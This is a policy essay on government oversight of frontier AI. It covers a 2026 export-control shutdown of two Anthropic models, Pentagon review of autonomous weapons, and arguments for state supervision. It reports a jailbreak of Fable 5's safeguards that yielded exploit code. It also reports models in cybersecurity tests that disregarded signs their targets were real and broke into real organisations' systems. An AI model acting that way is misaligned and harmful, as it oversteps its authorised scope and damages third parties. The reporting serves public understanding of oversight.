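| SB 53 | Yes | Weakly: mostly the developer's own reports | Weakly: can penalise broken promises, cannot stop a release | Partly: courts and legislature, but many reports are confidential |
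| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Weakly: mostly the developer's own reports | Weakly: as in California | Partly: courts and legislature |
| EU AI Act | Mostly: the Commission also promotes European AI | Yes: documents and its own tests, though weaker for internal models | Yes, for models on the European market | Yes: EU courts and the European Parliament |
| Britain's AISI | Mostly: its ministry also promotes the industry | Partly: good access, if the lab agrees | No | Yes: ministers answer to Parliament |
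| China's rules | Partly: the state also backs its AI companies | Partly: tests of public services | Yes, for public services | No independent body |

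## The June 2026 export order and the shutdown of two models

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 ruled out using the order itself to require licences for frontier models. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. The department relied on export law, which no American government had used to cut off an AI model already in public use.

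### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. They share an underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had filters meant to block dangerous requests. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic told the government several times about the planned release, and the government did not object.

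On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called officials to say that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

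The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those in the United States without permanent residence and those on Anthropic's own staff. Americans were still allowed to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

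The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports this account, in which the administration acted "reluctantly". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Both accounts could be true, since a company that thought the weakness trivial might well refuse to withdraw a product over it.

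### How serious the weakness was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it.

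Anthropic ran those tests itself and gave Moussouris the report, so this evidence is not fully independent. Sacks replied that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. He would be right if the bypass had unlocked the abilities that set Mythos apart, but nothing made public suggests that it did.

Officials may have had another reason to hurry. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House never raised this. If the suspicion was sound, it was a much stronger reason for urgency than Amazon's report, but Anthropic could not respond to it without being told.

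### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives wrote to the government that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day.

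By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, considered both extraordinarily strong. The company promised the government more early access to future models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests. It was already doing some of this. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The June 2 order, however, had not required approval.

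### Is using a model an export?

The Export Administration Regulations are the Commerce Department's rules on civilian products and knowledge that could also have military uses. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". An engineer in Texas may therefore need a licence to show controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague in the same office.

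Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone use Fable counts as a release. The user types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department has said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Companies have also widely taken three opinions the department published between 2009 and 2014 to mean that remote use of software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it, though legislatures sometimes pass bills only to remove a doubt.

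The government could reply that a foreign user could acquire much of what makes the technology valuable without seeing the weights, through distillation. In distillation, a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese labs copy its models' abilities in this way.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a patient expert can reconstruct the source code from it. Likewise, the Review argues, using a model should not count as a release just because distillation is possible. This reading of the rules is persuasive, but distillation may still be harmful, and Congress may need to change the law if it wants to control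 it.

The strength of the government's case also depends on what exactly it says was exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between the weights, dangerous answers and any use of the model at all:

| What the department might count as the export | Whom the control would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Few, but customers never receive the weights |
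| Dangerous answers, such as help with attack software | Users who receive such answers | The letter controlled whole models and named no type of answer |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | The department has long treated remote use of software as outside the rules |

Only the broadest of these theories, that letting people use Fable counts as releasing it, supports what the letter demanded. But the regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public. Under that theory, Anthropic could argue that Fable was exempt because it had been released to the whole world three days before the order.

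Even if using a model is an export, Lutnick needed legal grounds to control exports of these two. He cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule against diverting products to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The risk of diversion to those services does not by itself explain why a Canadian needed a licence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing diversion, but finds no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

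### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. As Rasser (2026) summarises the case in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Legion argued that the order exceeded every law that could support it. The company relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion also told the court that losing Fable was threatening its survival.

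The company dropped the suit once access returned. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, confirms this in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge decided whether using a hosted model is an export, so the department can still make the same claim again. An order that lasts 18 days can do major commercial damage and end before a court rules on it.

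### Whether the speed was justified

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives the case for acting fast. If officials believe that foreigners can get at dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards, because the government can restore a model within days but can't undo an attack on a hospital or a power grid. On the first evening nobody could be sure that Amazon's bypass was the only one, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a way to defeat Fable's safeguards much more broadly.

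Even some people who found the evidence weak support this argument. Mowshowitz concludes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no real bypass, but he thinks the White House needs the power to take a model offline and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* takes the opposite view, calling export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. The order's scope is harder to defend than its speed. Amazon's report concerned Fable's safeguards, yet the order also took Mythos away from organisations Anthropic had vetted and that were using it for defence. It barred Anthropic's foreign engineers too, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the fault.

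The government also took no action against other models, including those that could do everything described in Amazon's report. An official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. This distinction makes sense if the worry was what a more serious bypass might unlock, but the government had not published the level, so no other lab could check whether its models reached it.

Some observers suspected the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, publicly celebrated it, while Sacks denied any connection. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, after a technical fix and promises of cooperation, which fits a security concern better than revenge. A short suspension of Fable was probably defensible given what officials feared that Friday, but the case for banning both models worldwide until the department was satisfied is much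 weaker.

### A power to stop without a procedure

The episode shows that the American government can force the shutdown of a leading model within a day of hearing about a problem. But it has this power by accident, through export law and Anthropic's inability to check its users' nationality. A lab that could check could have kept serving Americans. The order did not bar Anthropic's American employees from training a more dangerous model, and a similar order would do little about an open model already released.

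Developers had no published test for predicting such an order. On June 18 four House members, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access and who would decide. A company ordered to shut down its main product would ordinarily expect to know these things.

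The department also had no duty to explain itself publicly. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no evidence for it.

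Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter. An evaluation could have been done that quickly, because the government had helped to test Fable before its release, but outsiders cannot judge the evaluation's quality. Kessler also said that the letter, unlike an application for an export licence, did not need review by other departments.

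The department's letter of June 26 shows that it could have exempted trusted organisations and Anthropic's staff from the start. Mayer Brown suggests that it could also publish a control with technical thresholds for all developers. But officials had no established procedure for ordering a repair or closer monitoring while Fable stayed available to ordinary users. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency with graded powers of this kind.

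Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make labs less open with the government, Nolan reports. The Pentagon dispute had already given labs reason to be cautious. Among foreign politicians who reacted, Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

American developers seem to have become more careful about releasing models without the government's agreement. On June 26 another developer, at the government's request, limited its new models to a small group of trusted partners. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next lab come forward when the June 2 procedure was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

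## Rules for the state's own AI projects

The rules for private developers do not cover most of the AI that a government builds or adapts for its own armed forces. In the United States, Pentagon officials supervise these projects under the department's own directives, while Congress and its auditors check on them from outside. Most of these checks predate general-purpose AI and were designed to oversee weapons and budgets.

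### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on AI in weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal order. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

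The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional researcher's explanation that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, after which it may operate alone. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the earlier version either.

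Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials at two points:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design allows for human judgement, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, and that plans for testing exist.
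2. Before the military puts the weapon into use, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The three now look at results, such as whether the weapon worked under realistic conditions and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

Each of these officials can therefore block a weapon and see nearly everything about it, but they are not independent. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also oversees DARPA, so he can be asked to approve a weapon that grew out of research he directs. The standard is also relative. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the same officials decide what is acceptable.

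In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the whole review.

### What the directive leaves out

The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision made the process clearer without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons. Some weapons are exempt from the review, such as supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a ship or base. The exemption is sensible because a crew may have only seconds to respond to a large attack.

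Leaving cyber weapons out of Directive 3000.09 is harder to justify. The government shut down Claude Fable 5 because it feared what foreigners might do with the model's hacking abilities, but the Pentagon could build an autonomous hacking system without a review under the directive. Other rules would still apply, including one that requires the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees about sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours, though the operation has already begun by then.

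The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. An AI system that sorts intelligence and proposes targets may affect who is killed more than the missile does, but it is unclear whether the directive covers it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* raises this problem for AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system.

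The categories can be hard to apply even to ordinary weapons. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks. The drones count as semi-autonomous because an officer selected the formation. But the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, they are arguably choosing targets themselves, and it is unclear whether the officer is still responsible for what they hit.

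President Trump ordered an update of the directive on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and must now review it every year. No new version appears to be public. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

### Lawyers, testers and ethics advisers

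Military lawyers must review every new weapon, with or without AI. They ask, for example, whether a treaty bans it and whether a commander can aim it at military targets without hitting civilians indiscriminately. An autonomous weapon that goes through the senior review needs a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before use. The lawyers can see the design and the plans for using it, and officials should not approve a weapon that the lawyers find illegal. But a legal weapon can still make an accidental war more likely, and the legal review does not cover that risk.

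The lawyers also work for the department whose weapons they examine. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks". Their successors may well give honest advice, but they know their predecessors were dismissed.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it worked. The director reports to the secretary and to Congress. The office approves test plans for major programmes and evaluates whether the tests were realistic, including against an enemy who adapts. For autonomous weapons, the directive also requires an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour nobody designed into the system. The director cannot forbid a weapon, but a major programme normally cannot go into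 full production until the director has reported on its tests.

This office is probably the Pentagon's best internal check, and it is shrinking. Hegseth cut it to about 45 government staff in May 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Most of DARPA's own ethics reviews are advisory. The agency brings in specialists to discuss the "ethical, legal and societal implications" of a programme with its manager, ideally while the design can still change, but a manager who disagrees with them can generally carry on. One of DARPA's research programmes, ASIMOV, tries to measure how ethically difficult a military situation would be for an autonomous system.

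Experiments on people face a stricter check, because an ethics board must approve them and can stop them. But under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the research findings. A board could object to a danger to the pilot who sits in DARPA's AI-flown F-16, for example, but not to the danger that such aircraft might one day pose to everyone else.

### Congress

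Congress has more power over military AI than any other body outside the Pentagon, since it can refuse to pay for a project or forbid it by law. In 2003 it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme to search huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. The press had written about the programme and much of the public hated it. Some of the research nevertheless continued at the NSA, with money from the classified part of the budget.

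Congress's access to information about a project depends on how secret the project is. Members of the defence and intelligence committees and their cleared staff can receive classified briefings, but for the most sensitive programmes the secretary may brief only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Those members can ask questions, but they can hardly consult an outside engineer about the answers.

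Congress sets many of the Pentagon's duties in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Basumallik and colleagues trace how Congress has gradually demanded more information about Directive 3000.09. The act for the 2024 fiscal year requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, so the committees should learn of an update even if the public does not. The 2025 act requires yearly reports on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must also notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the review and explain why and for how long, but it does not have to tell them if it later extends the waiver.

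The 2026 act also set up the AI Futures Steering Committee, the first body in the Pentagon with a legal duty to prepare for much more general AI. The committee covers advanced AI up to artificial general intelligence. Lawfare notes that the act does not define this term, which usually means a system that could do most jobs that require human thinking. The committee must forecast how such AI will develop, study what adversaries are doing, and propose a policy for adopting and controlling the technology, with safeguards that keep people in charge of decisions. Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027.

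The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee. One of them grants waivers from Directive 3000.09 and the other approves weapons under it, so the committee has ample authority but is not independent. It has no budget or staff of its own and has to meet only once a quarter. The Pentagon was supposed to set it up by April 1, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that it had done so. They fear that the committee's busy members will hand the work to subordinates and produce a report that avoids the difficult questions. The committee will continue until the end of 2027 but has nothing to deliver after January.

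A separate section of the act creates a team to assess the AI models that the Pentagon already uses. The team must finish its assessment method by June 2027 and apply it to major systems by January 2028. That is a long wait in a field where labs release new models every few months. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, which could exclude a very powerful model used only by a small secret unit.

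Congress may go further in the 2027 act. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the review under 3000.09 into law, so that a secretary could no longer abolish it alone. The draft would require autonomous weapons to keep records of how they select targets, and to have a way for people to take over. It would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, though not to choose nuclear targets. Both the Senate draft and one from the House Armed Services Committee would create a system for reporting AI incidents in the Pentagon. The Senate draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, so the committee evidently does not see the rules as an obstacle to wider use. The final act could differ a good deal from either draft.

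The Pentagon does not always wait for Congress to authorise its projects. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, explains that a command of this kind needs authority from Congress. The project's leaders plan to consult legislators by the end of December. According to their memo, if no law follows, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress could still refuse to fund the command, but stopping one that already has a commander and staff is harder than declining to create it.

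### Inspectors general and the GAO

The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste, crime and failures to follow the rules. The inspector general can demand documents and send investigators with clearances into secret programmes, but can only recommend changes. By law the secretary of defence may block an inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other national security matters. Congress must then be told, which should deter a secretary from using this power casually.

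The president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is safer from this kind of pressure because it works for Congress. It has auditors with security clearances and a legal right to most government records, but it has weaker access to intelligence work and can only make recommendations. In October 2026 the GAO reported on the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. As of February, that office had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*), too few to examine the whole American military's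 AI projects in any depth.

Audits of this kind usually check whether the Pentagon is following its own policy. If the policy accepts a large risk, an auditor can point this out but has no standard to judge it by. In his strategy memo of January 9, which required "any lawful use" clauses in contracts, Hegseth also told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An office that moved fast and skipped some safety work could fairly say it was following instructions.

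### Exemptions for national security

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company develops them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the legislators considered international law better suited to the conduct of war. The exemption ends if someone uses the system for another purpose, such as ordinary policing. The act therefore covers a general-purpose model that a company sells to both banks and armies, but not a system that it builds only for an army. Each country decides how to supervise these exempt systems.

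American law separates "national security systems", such as those for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces, from the government's other computers. Civilian agencies follow AI rules from the White House budget office, but national security systems are exempt. Under these rules, agencies must test AI and assess its impact before using it for decisions with serious effects on people. They also publish lists of how they use AI.

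President Biden issued separate rules for national security AI in 2024, which banned uses such as removing people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Trump's June memorandum rescinded those rules and ordered a replacement within 90 days, along with a classified annex. The new policy should resemble the civilian one "to the extent appropriate", which leaves its drafters almost complete freedom. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and makes commanders responsible for respecting the law and civil liberties, but it gives no one a right to enforce any of this in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

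The memorandum also allows agencies to develop AI internally when commercial products do not meet their needs. If the Pentagon ever trained its own frontier model, the most important rules for it might be in the classified annex.

### The Super Intelligence Office

In autumn 2026, the Pentagon's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, became the Super Intelligence Office under the September order that also renamed CAISI. The new name does not mean that the office has built a superintelligence, and it does not change any laws on AI.

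The loss of public information about the office matters more than its new name. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now lists only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, while earlier versions named other senior officials. The office runs the Maven Smart System, which brings together intelligence and helps commanders plan operations. In November Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of it. An anonymous source said that the director appointed in the summer had left and that several other senior posts were empty.

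Some of this may be ordinary confusion after a reorganisation, and Congress can still ask for the names in private. But the office also has supervisory duties. Directive 3000.09 requires it to monitor AI in autonomous weapons, and its head leads the team that must assess the Pentagon's models by 2028. The office will therefore assess AI that it has itself spread through the armed forces, and outsiders no longer know who most of its leaders are.

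### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that oversight of this kind will work less well for AI than it did for older technology. One "black box" is the secrecy that keeps courts, the public and most of Congress from seeing much of what military and intelligence agencies do. The other is the AI model, because even its developers may not understand why it produced a particular output. When an agency uses such a model in secret, overseers struggle to judge whether the agency is acting lawfully and competently.

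Secrecy and opacity each make the usual remedy for the other less effective. A cleared investigator can ask the officer in a secret programme why he chose a target, but an officer who relied on a model may not be able to explain the choice. Thousands of outsiders can test an opaque model for faults, but only if it is public. Amazon's researchers, for example, found a way around Fable's safeguards within days of its release.

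Secret programmes already have overseers with clearances, in congressional committees, the inspector general's office and the GAO. These overseers can examine the programmes from the inside, and sometimes do so thoroughly. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff reviewed millions of pages of CIA records for its 2014 report on torture. But access alone did not lead Congress to stop the NSA from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Cleared overseers knew about the programme for years, and Congress ended it only in 2015, two years after a leak made it public.

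A security clearance also does not help anyone understand a model. Testing can partly make up for this, since an evaluator who sees a drone attack a bus in a trial knows that the drone should be grounded, even without knowing why it attacked. Deeks's argument is therefore weaker for a weapon with a narrow task, which can be tested repeatedly, than for a general-purpose model that advises on thousands of questions. In both cases, testing requires enough cleared people with the technical skill to run and interpret the tests, and the Pentagon has been cutting its testing office. Deeks would have the president approve the riskiest uses of AI and inform Congress of them, much as American law already requires for covert action.

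### How the checks compare

The scores below use the same four conditions as those for private developers.

| Check | Independent of the project | Can see inside it | Can make it change course | Answers to someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review under 3000.09 | No: the reviewers also run research and buying | Yes, for weapons within its scope | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | Partly: reports to Congress |
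| Legal review | Weakly: the department's own lawyers | Mostly: the design and planned use | Yes, on legal grounds only | Weakly: few outsiders see the reviews |
| Operational testing office | Mostly: separate from developers, but the Pentagon controls its staffing | Yes, for the programmes it oversees | Partly: can delay full production | Yes: the secretary and Congress |
| DARPA's ethics advisers | Weakly: DARPA chooses them | Partly: what the manager shows them | No | Weakly: DARPA itself |
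| AI Futures Steering Committee | No | Yes, if its members make the effort | Partly: its leaders have the power, but its task is to propose policy | Partly: one report to Congress |
| Congressional committees | Mostly, though some members have contractors in their districts | Partly: fewer members see the most secret work | Yes, through Congress's control of money and law | Yes, but voters cannot judge secret work |
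| Inspector general | Partly: the president can dismiss the holder | Mostly: the secretary can block some inquiries | No | Yes: Congress |
| GAO | Yes | Mostly: weaker access to intelligence | No | Yes: Congress |

The Pentagon's own reviewers have better access to its projects than CAISI has to the labs' projects, and more power to stop them. Their main weakness is that they are part of the organisation that wants the weapon. Congress is independent and has power, but it often gets its information from the Pentagon.

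For a DARPA project, several of the checks in the table come late. 3000.09 first requires senior approval at formal development, which begins only after engineers have completed a preliminary design. Tests and experiments do not count as putting a weapon into use. The new team for assessing AI models is required to assess only major systems, and the act excludes systems that exist solely for research or testing from that category. DARPA's planned swarm of 100,000 agents could therefore reach the end of its programme without any of these reviews. During that time, DARPA's own managers and Michael's office would do most of the supervising, unless a congressional committee or an auditor chose to investigate.

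## The argument for state oversight and the risk it starts from

The gaps in these checks matter only if advanced AI is dangerous enough to need them. People who want the state to supervise AI projects usually rely on four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Developers left alone take more of that risk than society should accept.
3. Private arrangements, such as insurance and paid auditors, cannot correct this, and the state can.
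4. State supervision removes more risk than it adds.

They conclude that the state should oversee the projects that build advanced AI, whether a company or one of its own agencies runs them.

The argument needs all four premises. For instance, if developers were already careful enough, supervising them would waste money, however terrible the possible catastrophe. The word "could" in premise 1 also leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. Many technologies could conceivably cause one, so the chance has to be large enough to justify supervision despite its drawbacks, including expense and delays to useful AI.

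### Who has made the argument

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, described this risk early on, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a post by the AI risk research institute MIRI, quotes his warning that robots might "prove indiscriminately destructive" unless people programmed them carefully. But Posner thought such machines were decades away. Parson (2007) reports in *The Big One*, a review of the book, that Posner set them aside and concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism.

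Posner's method has lasted better than his choice of risks. He divided what society spends each year on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gave the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. The world was spending about $4 million a year on the threat from asteroids. An asteroid two kilometres wide might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion if each life is worth $2 million. That spending would be about right if the chance of such a strike were about 1 in 750 million a year. The estimated chance was about 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that the world should spend more.

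Parson found that this method does not account for whether more spending would help, a weakness that matters for AI too. If no available measure can make a disaster less likely, the right amount to spend on prevention is nothing, however bad the disaster would be. A large risk from AI therefore justifies state oversight only if the oversight would reduce that risk.

Ten years later, in the Future of Humanity Institute paper *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and six colleagues explained why governments and markets neglect such risks. They treated safety from global catastrophe as a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so even a large country gets only a small share of the benefit from what it spends. The costs of regulation also fall on a few companies, which lobby hard against it, while the benefits are spread widely and many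 of the people who would receive them are not yet born. The paper proposed mild measures, such as official reviews of the risks and compulsory insurance for dangerous research.

Posner imagined machines that became self-aware and refused to take orders from a "dumber species". Bostrom argued, as MIRI explains, that a powerful system could do harm without rebelling. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system with no hostility towards people might still take resources they need to live.

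Lawyers and defence experts then asked which institutions should act. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, called AI a "public risk", meaning a danger that producers spread widely and that those exposed can neither understand nor control. Courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, which may be too late in a catastrophe. Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems without requiring anyone to have a licence. Developers of certified systems would have limited liability for harm, while developers of other systems would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

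Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, applied the argument to the armed forces in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He predicted that the American national security establishment would sometimes "lose control of what it creates". He recommended better design, plans for accidents and cooperation with adversaries, measures the military would largely carry out itself. He accepted much of premises 1 and 2 but did not call for an outside supervisor.

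Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, came closest to making the whole argument. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if necessary. Developers would have to show that their plans were safe, since tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. They also warned that militaries and governments, like companies, might cut corners.

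Some recent advocates ask for less, because they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 officials and experts at the US Capitol in September 2025. The attendees' guesses about when AI might match human abilities varied widely. They favoured "no-regrets" steps, such as more government testing and planning, that would be useful no matter who turned out to be right.

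### The evidence of 2026

Bengio and colleagues give two good theoretical reasons to expect some AI systems to do things their developers did not intend. Developers train a system by rewarding it, but the reward rarely captures everything they want. The training examples also cannot cover every situation the system will meet later. Until recently, most of the evidence for such failures came from laboratory experiments.

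Anthropic disclosed several cases from the summer of 2026 in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the targets were real and carried on. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

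Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its cases. The models did roughly what the testers had asked, but to the wrong targets, which is very different from seeking power. Still, the developers had lost track of what their models were connected to, and the models' own judgement did not make up for the mistake. A more capable model could do far more damage after the same kind of error.

Models are quickly becoming more capable. In December Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two new OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every test run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave them extra access. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks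 that a model completes half the time. That time was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was more than a day for the best public models, on tasks mostly in software.

These results are strong evidence of ability, mainly in programming and hacking. A catastrophe would follow only if someone misused that ability on a very large scale or a system escaped control, and the defences also failed, and no test can measure how likely that is.

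### What 272 experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to estimate this risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

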